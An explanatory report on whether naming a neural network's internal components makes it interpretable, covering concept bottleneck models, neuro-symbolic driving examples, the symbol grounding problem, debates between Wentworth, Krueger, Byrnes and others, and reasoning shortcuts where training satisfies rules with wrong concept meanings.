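# Whether Labelling a Neural Network's Components Makes It Interpretable

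## What it means to label a network's components

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. One common approach is to label a system's components, which means naming its internal parts with human words. For example, if a variable in a self-driving car's software is labelled "pedestrian", an engineer who finds it switched on can report that the car stopped for a pedestrian. Researchers disagree about how far such labels make a system interpretable, because most of these systems learned their behaviour from data, and a learned component may respond to something other than what its label suggests.

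### Networks and training

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Small units called neurons multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer produces the network's output. In an image network, the first layers might respond to edges and basic shapes and the deeper ones to faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 experts.

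Developers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. They choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the correct ones, and lower it by gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the training program computes ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, to *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

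A component is any internal part of a network that one can single out and name. It may be a neuron, a variable, a node in a diagram, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons' activations). A concept is a property of the input that a component should track, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

In this report, "label" always means the human word on a component. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "label" for the correct output that comes with a training example, so "label accuracy" means how often the system's final answer is correct. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) uses both "concept labels" and "task labels" in one sentence. To avoid confusion, this report uses "task answer" for the output that developers train the system to give, such as "stop", and "concept annotation" for a human record of a concept's true value for a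 given input.

### A car with three named variables

The most direct way to label a network's components is for a designer to choose the labels before training. Designers do this in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network, called the concept extractor, turns the input into values for a set of named concepts, and the rules derive the task's answer from those values.

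Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used a small driving example to study such systems, and Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, took it up again. A car's concept extractor takes in a dashboard-camera image and outputs three yes/no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The rule, in a slightly stricter form than the published one, is this: "go" exactly when green light is yes and the other two are no, and "stop" otherwise. (The 2026 version leaves the green light out of the rule, so that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.)

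Take an image of a red light at an empty crossing. The extractor gives probabilities rather than flat answers, and in the worked case of the 2026 paper these are 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. Three yes/no concepts make eight combinations, of which only one leads to "go". If the system treats the concepts as independent, that combination has probability

0.1 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.008,

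and "stop" gets the remaining 0.992. The likeliest single combination, at 0.648, is a red light with no green light and no pedestrian. An engineer who asks why the car stopped can therefore point to the red light.

Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logic, calculate the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concept values that fit it. Some other designs turn the rules into a penalty during training, some replace true and false with degrees of truth, and some work backwards from the right task answer to concept values that would produce it. When the extractor is certain about every concept, all these designs give the answer that ordinary logic would.

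Concept annotations are expensive, so designers usually train the whole system on images and task answers alone. The extractor then receives corrections only through the rule. For the image above, with "stop" as the right answer, the gradient pushes the value for green light down and the value for red light up, equally strongly. It also pushes the value for pedestrian up, an eighth as strongly, although the crossing is empty. The training data don't record which images show a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues warn that practitioners are still likely to assume that names and meanings match, as they do in ordinary logic programming. However, training can satisfy the rule with other meanings.

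### Labels from annotations, and labels added afterwards

Annotated data give a label firmer support. In a concept bottleneck model, developers train the network to predict named concepts first and then compute its task answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert an ordinary network into this kind of model. Developers resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and for each neuron they add a loss term that grows with the gap between its prediction and the annotation. A user can then correct a concept by hand and see how the answer changes. For example, if the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that prediction.

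They tried the method on two tasks. One was grading knee arthritis from x-rays, with 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was telling apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On held-out bird photographs, the bottleneck models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while linear classifiers trained to read the same attributes from a standard network got about 9% wrong, so training on the named attributes helped. The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate at identifying the birds, with 19.9% wrong against 17.5% for the standard network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard network.

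The annotations were less reliable than they appear from these figures. The bird records were noisy, so the researchers assigned each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A neuron labelled "black wings" therefore learned to match a fact about the species, which might not be true of the bird in the picture.

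Annotation is also expensive, and developers increasingly hand it to other models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and the concept layer learns to match similarity scores from CLIP, a network that compares images with text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with a library of over 33,000 concepts. The training text ran to more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for people to annotate, so they trained an annotator model to do it. How well the labels fit therefore depends partly on how well the annotator model works.

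Most large networks have no labelled components when training ends, so anyone who wants labels has to add them later. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. A researcher can isolate a component and try to work out its role, or start from a concept such as "pedestrian" and search the network for a corresponding component. Single neurons are often poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are usually directions in activation space that respond more selectively. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including sets for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A language model wrote short descriptions of the features, and the researchers scored each description by how well another model could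 predict the feature's activations from it. Later work on the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet found many millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*.

A label of this kind is a hypothesis about a component that already exists. In a bottleneck model, the designers choose the word first and then train the neuron to match it. The car's designers also choose their words first, but nothing in the training data trains each variable to match its own word.

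### Following the parts and knowing what they stand for

A system can be called "interpretable" because a person can follow how its parts produce the answer, or because they can know what the parts stand for. The car's rule has three conditions, and anyone can redo the arithmetic that led to 0.992. But redoing the arithmetic does not show whether the variable labelled "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians.

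A system can also be too complex to understand even when each of its parts has a clear meaning. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rule with a thousand conditions. No human could take in the whole rule, even if each condition were clear. The paper therefore lists three separate requirements: the model and its user must agree on the meaning of each concept, the concepts must determine the output, and the way the concepts combine must be simple enough for the user to reason about.

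Several recent works make much the same distinction under different names. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "functional transparency" for the structure of the calculation and "semantic transparency" for the variables in it. Madsen and colleagues separate "causal faithfulness" from "semantic faithfulness", and they build this separation into their definition of a concept as a pair of a variable that the model computes with and a description that a human sees. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes a distinction that looks similar but is different. It contrasts "functional" with "representation" interpretability, but a model has the latter when its answer depends only on the named concepts. This still concerns how the model reaches its answer, with the meaning of the concepts assumed.

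A match between label and meaning is harder to define exactly. Marconato and colleagues give a strict definition in the 2023 paper, under which the extractor has the intended concepts if the probabilities it assigns to them equal the true ones for every possible input. Barbiero and colleagues look at changes instead. They argue that a score of 1.3 for "size" means nothing in isolation, but if a person judges that a change to an image makes the apple in it larger, the model's score for "size" should also go up. Both definitions cover all inputs, including untested ones, which is a large part of why a match is hard to confirm.

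People also disagree about which of the two achievements should be called interpretability. The blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that interpretability means connecting a model's internal symbols to things outside it, and that labels contribute nothing to that connection.

### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), gave the usual name to the question of how a symbol comes to stand for a thing. Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, that explicit rules combine purely according to their shape. People can interpret the whole system as being about something. Harnad asked how that interpretation could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

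Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to their meanings. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way.

The proposed remedy is to connect a small set of elementary names to things through perception and build the other names from them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra the first time they see one. The word "zebra" is grounded through the simpler words. Harnad suggested connecting the elementary names to the world with a neural network that receives sensory input and feedback on the right names, and adjusts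 its weights until it names things correctly.

The neuro-symbolic car resembles Harnad's design, with a network underneath and combinations of named categories on top. But Harnad's network is given the right name for each thing as it learns, much as a concept bottleneck model is given concept annotations, while the car's extractor is given only "stop" or "go" as feedback.

Harnad was writing about models of the mind, and he says in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for cognitive modelling, not for AI in general. If a machine does everything its makers want with symbols alone, they have no reason to demand that the symbols have intrinsic meaning. That seems right for driving, since a car that always stops at the right moments is a good car whatever its variables track. People who read the variables do not need intrinsic meaning either, because the meaning can stay in the engineer's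 head, but they do need the variable "pedestrian" to be on when pedestrians are present and off when they are not. In what follows, "grounding" means this more modest link. Marconato and colleagues note that formal verification depends on it. Designers may want to prove, for example, that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The proof is about the variable, so it applies to actual pedestrians only if the grounding is correct.

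## The argument that names do no work in the computation

A long-standing objection to treating a component's name as evidence of what it does is that the system would compute exactly the same things if the name were different. On this view, calling a variable in a car's software "pedestrian" gives no reason to think that the variable responds to pedestrians. AI researchers raised this objection against hand-written programs in the 1970s and have since extended it to causal diagrams and neuro-symbolic systems.

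### Renaming a symbol

The classic statement of this argument is by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), who made fun of three bad habits of AI researchers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer would like a piece of code to do rather than what it does. McDermott admitted to all three habits, according to a blog post of the same name by Jocelyn Paine (2009).

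Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the central passage of McDermott's argument. He wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Names like G0034 are "gensyms", meaningless new symbols that the programming language Lisp generates on request.

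McDermott applied the same test to semantic networks, diagrams of nodes and links that researchers used to store knowledge. A program might contain the entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), and its author would take the program to know that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming one node turns the entry into IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which, McDermott wrote, "looks much more dubious". In the essay *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, renamed the other two symbols as well, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody who reads that entry can tell whether it concerns happiness, apples or hamburgers.

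Yudkowsky turned this into a general test of knowledge by asking whether its owner could regenerate it after losing it. If someone deletes the entry "seven plus six is thirteen", a program that can add will produce the sum again, but one that merely stored the entry can't recover it. Similarly, someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognise the next beaver under any name, while someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not.

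A trained concept extractor does better by this standard than a semantic network. If someone deletes the word "pedestrian" from the car's software, the variable still turns on for some images and off for others, and a person could try to work out which by testing it on photographs. The HAPPINESS node had nothing inside it and no connection to anything that a person could test this way. But a trained component's name may still mislead, because the component may respond to something other than what the name suggests.

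Mitchell argues that wishful names mislead experts as well as the public, and that researchers give such names to tests too. After machines outscored people on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", journalists wrote headlines about computers overtaking people at reading and understanding language, although the benchmarks covered only narrow versions of those skills. These examples don't measure how often names mislead people, but they make McDermott's worry plausible.

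### The sprinkler network

McDermott's targets were easy, since hardly anyone now thinks that a node called HAPPINESS contains knowledge of happiness. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), applies the same test to models whose names seem much better justified.

Wentworth's example is a small network of the kind that Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal reasoning in computer science, made popular. The season affects whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. In such a Bayesian network, each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the entries:

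P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet).

The other probabilities follow by arithmetic. For example, a wet sidewalk makes rain more probable, but learning that the sprinkler was running makes rain less probable again, because the sprinkler already explains the water. These results agree with common sense, so the model looks very interpretable.

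Wentworth then relabels the same diagram. The season affects the temperature of a bedroom and how much its owner exercises, both of these affect how well the owner sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. With the same tables, the formula gives the same numbers. Learning that the owner slept well makes it more probable that they exercised, and then learning that the room was cool makes it less probable again. If random strings replace the words, the model has "the same content", in Wentworth's phrase, but no longer looks interpretable.

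Wentworth considers whether this is unfair to causal models, and grants that they solve a different problem from connecting words to objects. But Wentworth thinks interpretability is about that connection. With a neural network, success would mean something like finding a neuron that reliably activates in response to trees. With a causal model, it would mean taking a node, ignoring its name and working out what it corresponds to, and Wentworth thinks we are no better at this than at the neural version. Wentworth even suggests that people are lucky that deep learning is ahead, because its unnamed nodes accurately reflect how little anyone knows about them, while the name of a node called "sprinkler" can make people think they know what it means.

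### The argument in steps, and the driving rule

Neither McDermott nor Wentworth numbered the steps, but a fair reconstruction for learned systems is this:

1. What a system does depends on its inputs, weights and rules. The names of its components appear in none of these, so it behaves identically under any renaming.
2. A component's name is therefore no reason to believe that the component tracks the thing named.
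3. When a system learns from data, nobody sets by hand what its internal components track.
4. To interpret a system is to know what its components track.
5. Finding this out is the same task for a named component as for an unnamed neuron.
6. So a learned system with named components is no more interpretable than one without them.

If the three variables in the driving rule are called G1, G2 and G3 instead of green light, red light and pedestrian, the car still goes exactly when G1 is yes and G2 and G3 are both no. For the image of a red light at an empty crossing, the probability of "go" is still 0.008, and training adjusts the three variables just as it did under the old names.

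A reader can still learn from the renamed rule that G1 has to be on before the car can move, and that G2 and G3 each prevent it from moving. But G2 and G3 have identical roles, so swapping them leaves the rule unchanged, and the reader can't tell which is the light and which is the person. The rule would fit other machines equally well, such as a washing machine that starts exactly when its door is shut, its drum is not overloaded and there is no leak. An engineer who looks up why the car stopped will find that G2 stood at 0.9, but not what G2 represents.

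Step 1 seems beyond dispute for software of this kind, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. A pill has the same effect whatever is printed on its box, yet a pharmacy's label is excellent evidence of what the pill is, because pharmacies reliably match boxes to pills. A component's name could likewise be good evidence if the people who attached it had a reliable way of matching names to components. Step 1 implies only that evidence for a name has to come from outside the computation, either from how the component got its name or from later checks. McDermott's "until proven innocent" seems about right, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the name without assuming that the name is wrong.

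### Training a network to produce the right symbol

Neuro-symbolic systems might meet that burden, because a network connects their symbols to the world. In a 2025 forum thread, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a poster proposed them as a safer alternative to ordinary deep learning and gave HOUDINI as an example. HOUDINI searches for programs that combine small neural networks through standard operations such as "map", which applies a function to every item in a list, and "fold", which combines the items into one result. The poster hoped that understanding the combined functions would make such systems safer.

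The commenter tailcalled replied with only a link to Wentworth's post. Another commenter agreed that this was the real reason, saying that nobody knows of a neuro-symbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. But the same commenter thought it was a big mistake that so few alignment researchers work on one. Wentworth's post applies well to the proposal. Suppose a program runs one trained network on each image in a list and then adds up the results. It is clear from the program that it adds one number per image, but whether that number is the digit in the image depends entirely on the trained network.

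Wentworth had spelled out this version of the argument in October 2022, in an exchange with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. Wentworth wrote that people have to connect the symbols in the reasoning part of a system to the right structures in the network for the symbols to robustly mean what people intend. Training a network to produce certain symbols for certain inputs doesn't ensure that the symbols have the intended meaning, Wentworth argued, because maximising a training objective does not in general produce what its designers intended. Wentworth liked the overall design, with neural networks for grounding and readable logic on top, but claimed that interpretability has to come first.

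Krueger asked what "interpretability" meant in that claim. If it meant reverse engineering networks as researchers do now, the claim seemed false. If it meant understanding the grounding well enough to be justifiably confident in it, the claim also seemed false, because a system's symbols could be well grounded without anyone being able to know. If it just meant good grounding, the claim was a tautology.

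Krueger thought justified confidence might come from a principled understanding of how to train systems to ground their symbols as people want, from experiments, or from combining these with reverse engineering. Krueger did not expect these methods to give as much confidence as one would like, and saw that as a good argument for governance. Krueger also doubted that there is a clear boundary between symbols and non-symbols.

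Krueger's logic seems right. If a training method reliably produced the intended meaning, a component's name could be trusted without looking inside the network, for the same reason that the name on a pharmacy's box can be trusted. But neither Krueger nor Wentworth could point to such a method, and the methods designers have proposed for this purpose each depend on their own assumptions. Krueger's answer is also compatible with most of Wentworth's argument, because the evidence still comes from the training method or the experiments and not from the name.

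### Meanings from engineers and from data

Several commenters under Wentworth's post thought that people can supply the meanings. One asked whether engineers don't ground the symbols by choosing what each box in a diagram represents and defining how it depends on the system's inputs. Wentworth replied that the argument also applies to large hand-written programs. In practice, their variables do sometimes fail to match what they supposedly represent, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. But Wentworth conceded that the problem is "much more severe" in systems of the same size that are generated from data.

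The commenter took this as abandoning the claim in the title, since nobody had said that logical models were perfectly interpretable. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison must use the same task for both. A logical model could do anything a deep network does, but not if a person had to write its whole structure by hand. It would have to learn the structure, so nobody would have engineered the meanings.

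Another commenter seems right to conclude that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". A small network would also be interpretable if someone chose a meaning for every neuron and set the weights to match. The useful distinction is therefore between hand-built and learned components, whether in a network or a logical model. The driving system has both, since people wrote its rule and training produced its extractor.

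Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, argues that if programmers wrote everyday facts into an AI system's source code by hand, the code would grow so long and complicated that it became basically inscrutable. For example, to encode the fact that tires are usually black, they would also have to cover the many types of tire, the ones that aren't black and the ones that stop looking black when they get muddy.

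A researcher in probabilistic programming offered counterexamples under Wentworth's post: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software RenderMan, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. People wrote all three, and they remain readable and useful even though no single person may understand any of them completely. They are good evidence that hand-built models can become large without becoming opaque. But each covers a domain that people already knew how to describe, such as optics or the spread of disease. Designers use a trained network to find pedestrians in camera images because nobody has written a description that works.

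Hand-building a component does let people check its label against its definition. The commenter Alex Khripin imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It would fail in a deciduous forest in autumn, but Khripin called it interpretable because its users could predict that failure. Wentworth called it "not interpretable", since anyone who interprets it as a tree detector is wrong. The two agreed on the facts. Anyone who reads the code can see that the detector responds to green pixels and that the label "tree" doesn't fit, whereas a learned component has no such definition to compare with its label.

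Another reply is that the data come with names. One commenter objected that replacing the words with random strings changes a model's content, because it turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one. In Khripin's example, the value of "season" may come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a landscaping schedule or a sensor on the valve.

This is a good answer for Wentworth's own example. People can measure all five of Pearl's variables, and as long as the numbers for "rain" come from a rain gauge, nobody can seriously read the node as exercise. But the answer only covers components whose values people record or feed in. The driving system's three concepts lie between the images and the task answers, where nobody measured anything. Concept annotations extend the answer to components like these if they are right about each image. The annotations for the bird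 photographs that Koh and colleagues used often described the species rather than the particular image.

Even a name taken from a sensor can stop matching that sensor's reading. Khripin pointed out that training encourages a deep network to override the valve's signal when this improves accuracy. This may make the system more robust when the sensor breaks, but the network's value for "sprinkler" is then no longer the sensor's reading, and people may find it hard to discover what determines when the network overrides the sensor.

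### What a traceable structure adds

Other commenters rejected the idea that interpretation depends only on what the components track. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, cited Osbert Bastani's work on approximating complicated models with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether a value is above 3, and a person can trace any answer back through them. The researcher thought this alone "counts as victory" compared with a neural network.

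Someone replied that a tree that approximated GPT-3, a large language model, wouldn't be very interpretable. A person could trace a single decision, but would struggle to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. Anyone can rewrite a network that uses the common ReLU activation (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero) as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, although the tree may be enormous. So a decision tree isn't guaranteed to be very interpretable unless it is also small.

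The best argument for structure concerned Bayesian networks. The commenter argued that it would be a huge advance to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known algorithm for probabilistic inference on a large Bayesian network, even if the Bayesian network's nodes remained a mystery. People who use a Bayesian network directly have this knowledge from the start. Wentworth called the argument decent and accepted it at least partially, but added that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network, since both are circuits in which each part depends only on a few others.

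Structure can also give people control. If a system searches through possible plans, its designers can limit how many steps ahead it looks. In a later discussion, Byrnes objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and that it may need fewer than the intended plan. In the exchange with Krueger, Wentworth similarly doubted that a modular system's structure helps much if people don't know what the symbols passed between modules mean.

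The gain in the driving system is real but limited. Engineers can prove that the car never goes when G3 is certainly on, and they would notice at once if someone had written a rule that ignored G3. They know that G3 acts as a veto, and the only open question is what triggers it.

Structure is more informative when a name describes what a piece of code does, like "sort", than when it describes something in front of the camera, like "pedestrian". Some names of the first kind can be recovered from the code. One commenter said that a person can find the part of a program that computes a Fourier transform (which splits a signal into its frequencies) and replace it with a standard library function, without knowing what any of the symbols stand for. The probabilistic-programming researcher said that people had begun to use language models to make deliberately scrambled code readable again, and expected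 the same techniques to work on code that machines write.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even a rich structure cannot settle those meanings. His argument reinterprets any language using a permutation π, a rule that exchanges the objects in the world among themselves without leaving any out. A name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to π(*x*). "The cat is asleep" is then true under the new reading exactly when it was true under the old one, because π(*x*) is among the exchanged sleepers exactly when *x* is among the original ones. The same holds for every other sentence, so no number of true sentences can determine what the words refer to. The usual reply is that causes determine it, so "cat" refers to cats because cats lead people to use the word. Putnam objected that the word "cause"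 could be reinterpreted too. Defenders of the causal view, such as Michael Devitt, answered that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whatever anyone says about it. The causal reply is encouraging for engineers, because they can test whether pedestrians turn G3 on. But a variable may respond to several things that usually occur together, and a causal connection to all of them does not show which one the variable tracks.

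### Whether fewer unnamed parts are easier to read

Byrnes accepted the main point of Wentworth's post but thought the title was too strong. Suppose deep learning needs *N* unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and probabilistic programming needs *M*, a much smaller number. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the second system is more interpretable and the title is wrong. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, basically neither system is interpretable, and it would be misleading to recommend the smaller one for its interpretability. Byrnes suggested changing the title to the claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

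A respondent to Byrnes questioned whether *M* would be much smaller, arguing that probabilistic programs that learn flexibly from data need about as many parameters as deep networks. They need far fewer only when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all that can be learned from them.

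For a neuro-symbolic system, the comparison depends on what one counts. *M* looks tiny if one counts only the driving system's three named variables, but the network that computes their values could easily have millions of unnamed weights. Anyone who wants to know what G3 responds to has to examine that network, so a fair count would include it.

Byrnes later illustrated the doubt about scale by comparing two ways to classify images, a network with 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python code containing a million nonsense variable names. Byrnes considered the code "obviously less inscrutable on the margin", but not by much. The other participant replied that people can prove things about code more easily, and can use a program to rewrite it into a more readable form that does the same thing. Their example was modular arithmetic (the kind people use with clocks), which a small neural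 network had learned to do with Fourier transforms but which takes one obvious line of Python. Byrnes answered that the line of Python has no unlabelled parameters, and that no system could accomplish a real-world task that way.

One commenter under Wentworth's post estimated how much good labels would help with a very large model. The commenter imagined a deep network turned into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. Out of 1,000 units of progress needed to understand such models well enough to trust them with critical decisions, the commenter guessed that this would contribute between 1 and 5. The guess rests only on intuition, but the difficulty is the same as with the rule of a thousand clear conditions that Barbiero and colleagues described.

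In the comments, Wentworth agreed that a probabilistic model will be "quantitatively more interpretable for the same system", or will let people handle a somewhat more complex system at the same level of interpretability. Wentworth maintained only that the central problem, how the internal parts correspond to things in the world, is basically the same for both. This claim is weaker than the one in the title, and the comments contain no good argument against it for models whose components are learned.

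### Defining every term step by step

Anyone could compare the green-pixel detector's name with its definition. In *Research Agenda* (2025), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a way to get such definitions for everything a system learns. A process would take in a large and varied body of data and produce a world-model, a store of knowledge about how the world works, in a symbolic language that people can read.

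Ruthenis wants to reach this goal through compression. A program that stored a huge collection of text in as little space as possible would have to exploit the regularities in the text, many of which reflect regularities in the world. The shortest description would also avoid repetition, so whatever several low-level variables have in common would appear once, in a higher-level variable. Ruthenis expects the result to resemble the way people understand complicated things such as the body, where cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs.

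The shortest description might use concepts that are foreign to people. Ruthenis's solution is to measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. The compression process can then introduce any new concept, but the definition counts towards the total length. Ruthenis argues that a definition in the form of a neural network would be long, because it has to specify every weight separately. The shortest definitions should instead consist of steps that are each simple once the reader knows the earlier ones. To understand any part of the model, a person would trace its terms back to definitions in plain Python and then work forward again.

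If Ruthenis's approach worked, it would directly answer McDermott and Yudkowsky. If someone deleted every English name in the model, a patient reader could restore them from the definitions. The approach resembles Harnad's remedy for the dictionary problem, in which new terms are built from a small set of terms the reader already has. But Harnad's elementary terms are connected to things by perception, while Ruthenis's are operations on data. A definition of "pedestrian" would end in conditions on recorded data such as pixels or text, and a person would still have to judge whether those conditions pick out pedestrians. That judgment is much easier to make from a readable definition than from a million weights.

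Ruthenis expects two main objections. The first is that advanced world-models are inherently messy. Ruthenis answers that the human world-model is a counterexample, because people can reason about their own knowledge in symbols despite a very limited working memory. The second is that neuro-symbolic methods have consistently failed to do anything useful. Ruthenis attributes this to how those methods learn, because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one. The proposed process can use any method, as long as it ends with a symbolic structure.

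A compression program can include a neural network's training procedure instead of its weights, and train the network again as it unpacks the data. An opaque network might then be part of a very short description, which casts doubt on the argument that neural networks need long descriptions, since that argument assumes the description has to contain the weights. Ruthenis also argues that translation into a readable language adds only a fixed amount to the description's length, since a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with the help of an interpreter. This doesn't limit how long it takes to find the readable description.

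The agenda was at an early stage when Ruthenis published it. It has three subproblems: how to learn an abstraction from the variables that make it up, how to recognise a familiar structure in different variables, and how to sort raw data into sets suitable for the other two. Ruthenis described the theory for the first as well developed, but had not yet formalised the second and had only preliminary ideas about the third.

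The appeal to human knowledge may also be weakest for labels like "pedestrian". Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that parts of people's world-models may be accessible only to intuition, without definitions anyone could state, but considers human knowledge "symbolic enough". How to recognise a pedestrian seems to be one of those parts. People do it easily but cannot write down how, so their ability is no evidence that a short, readable definition exists.

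## How training can satisfy every rule with the wrong meanings

Designers who train a neuro-symbolic system without concept annotations expect the rules to make up for the missing annotations. If a self-driving car can reach its answers only through variables labelled "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", and it answers correctly on thousands of images, it seems that the variables must mean what their labels suggest.

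A system can give the right answer on every training image and obey its rules every time while its variables track the wrong things. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the name "reasoning shortcut" for this. In machine learning, "shortcut" already referred to a network's reliance on an accidental clue, such as a watermark that appears on all the photographs of horses. A reasoning shortcut can occur without such a clue in the data, because the rules themselves can allow the wrong meanings.

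### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Let *f* be the concept extractor and β the rule. For each image *x*, training compares β(*f*(*x*)) with the right answer. The loss depends on the concept values only through the answer β computes from them, so two extractors that always lead to the same answers get the same loss, even if their concept values differ.

An extractor might swap two variables, so that "red light" turns on for pedestrians and "pedestrian" turns on for red lights. The driving rule treats the two variables alike, so the swap can't change any answer.

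Suppose a pedestrian is crossing while the light is green. A good extractor might output 0.9 for green light, 0.1 for red light and 0.9 for pedestrian. The probability of "go" is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.081.

The swapped extractor outputs 0.9 for green light, 0.9 for red light and 0.1 for pedestrian, which gives

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.081.

Both extractors give "stop" a probability of 0.919 and have the same loss. Further training will make both more confident, but nothing in the loss pushes the swapped extractor towards the good one.

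An engineer who asks why the car stopped will find "red light" at 0.9 and report that the light was red, when it was green. This explanation is false, even though the car made the right decision and anyone can check that it applied the rule correctly.

A shortcut can also merge two concepts. If "red light" activates for both red lights and pedestrians, and "pedestrian" never activates, every answer is still right, but no pedestrians would appear in the car's records.

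Neither error affects the car's driving as long as the rule stays the same, but the errors matter when someone reuses the variables. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, designers move the extractor to an ambulance and add a rule that in an emergency it may proceed, even at a red light, if there are no pedestrians on the street. With the swapped variables, the ambulance would drive on when someone was in the road and wait at a red light when the road was clear of pedestrians.

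The problem doesn't depend on how a system handles its rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* first proved that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog, the probabilistic system, but argues that they can occur whenever the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong concept values. Softening the rules into degrees of truth, or turning them into a penalty, usually preserves the solutions that fit the answers perfectly, including the unintended ones.

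### Counting the wrong meanings

The swap is one of many possible shortcuts for the car, and a formula gives their total number. Here, *g* is the true combination of concept values in an image. A remapping α is a function that maps each true combination *g* to the combination α(*g*) that the extractor outputs. If the extractor works as intended, α(*g*) = *g*. For the swap, α(green, red, pedestrian) = (green, pedestrian, red).

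In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues count the remappings that leave every task answer right:

*N* = Σ over α in *A* of 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in *S*].

Here *A* is the set of remappings that the extractor can implement, and *S* is the set of true combinations that occur in the training data. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. *N* is therefore the number of remappings for which the rule still gives the right answer on every combination in the training data. The intended remapping is always one of these, so there are *N* − 1 shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image determines the true values of the concepts and that these values determine the right answer.

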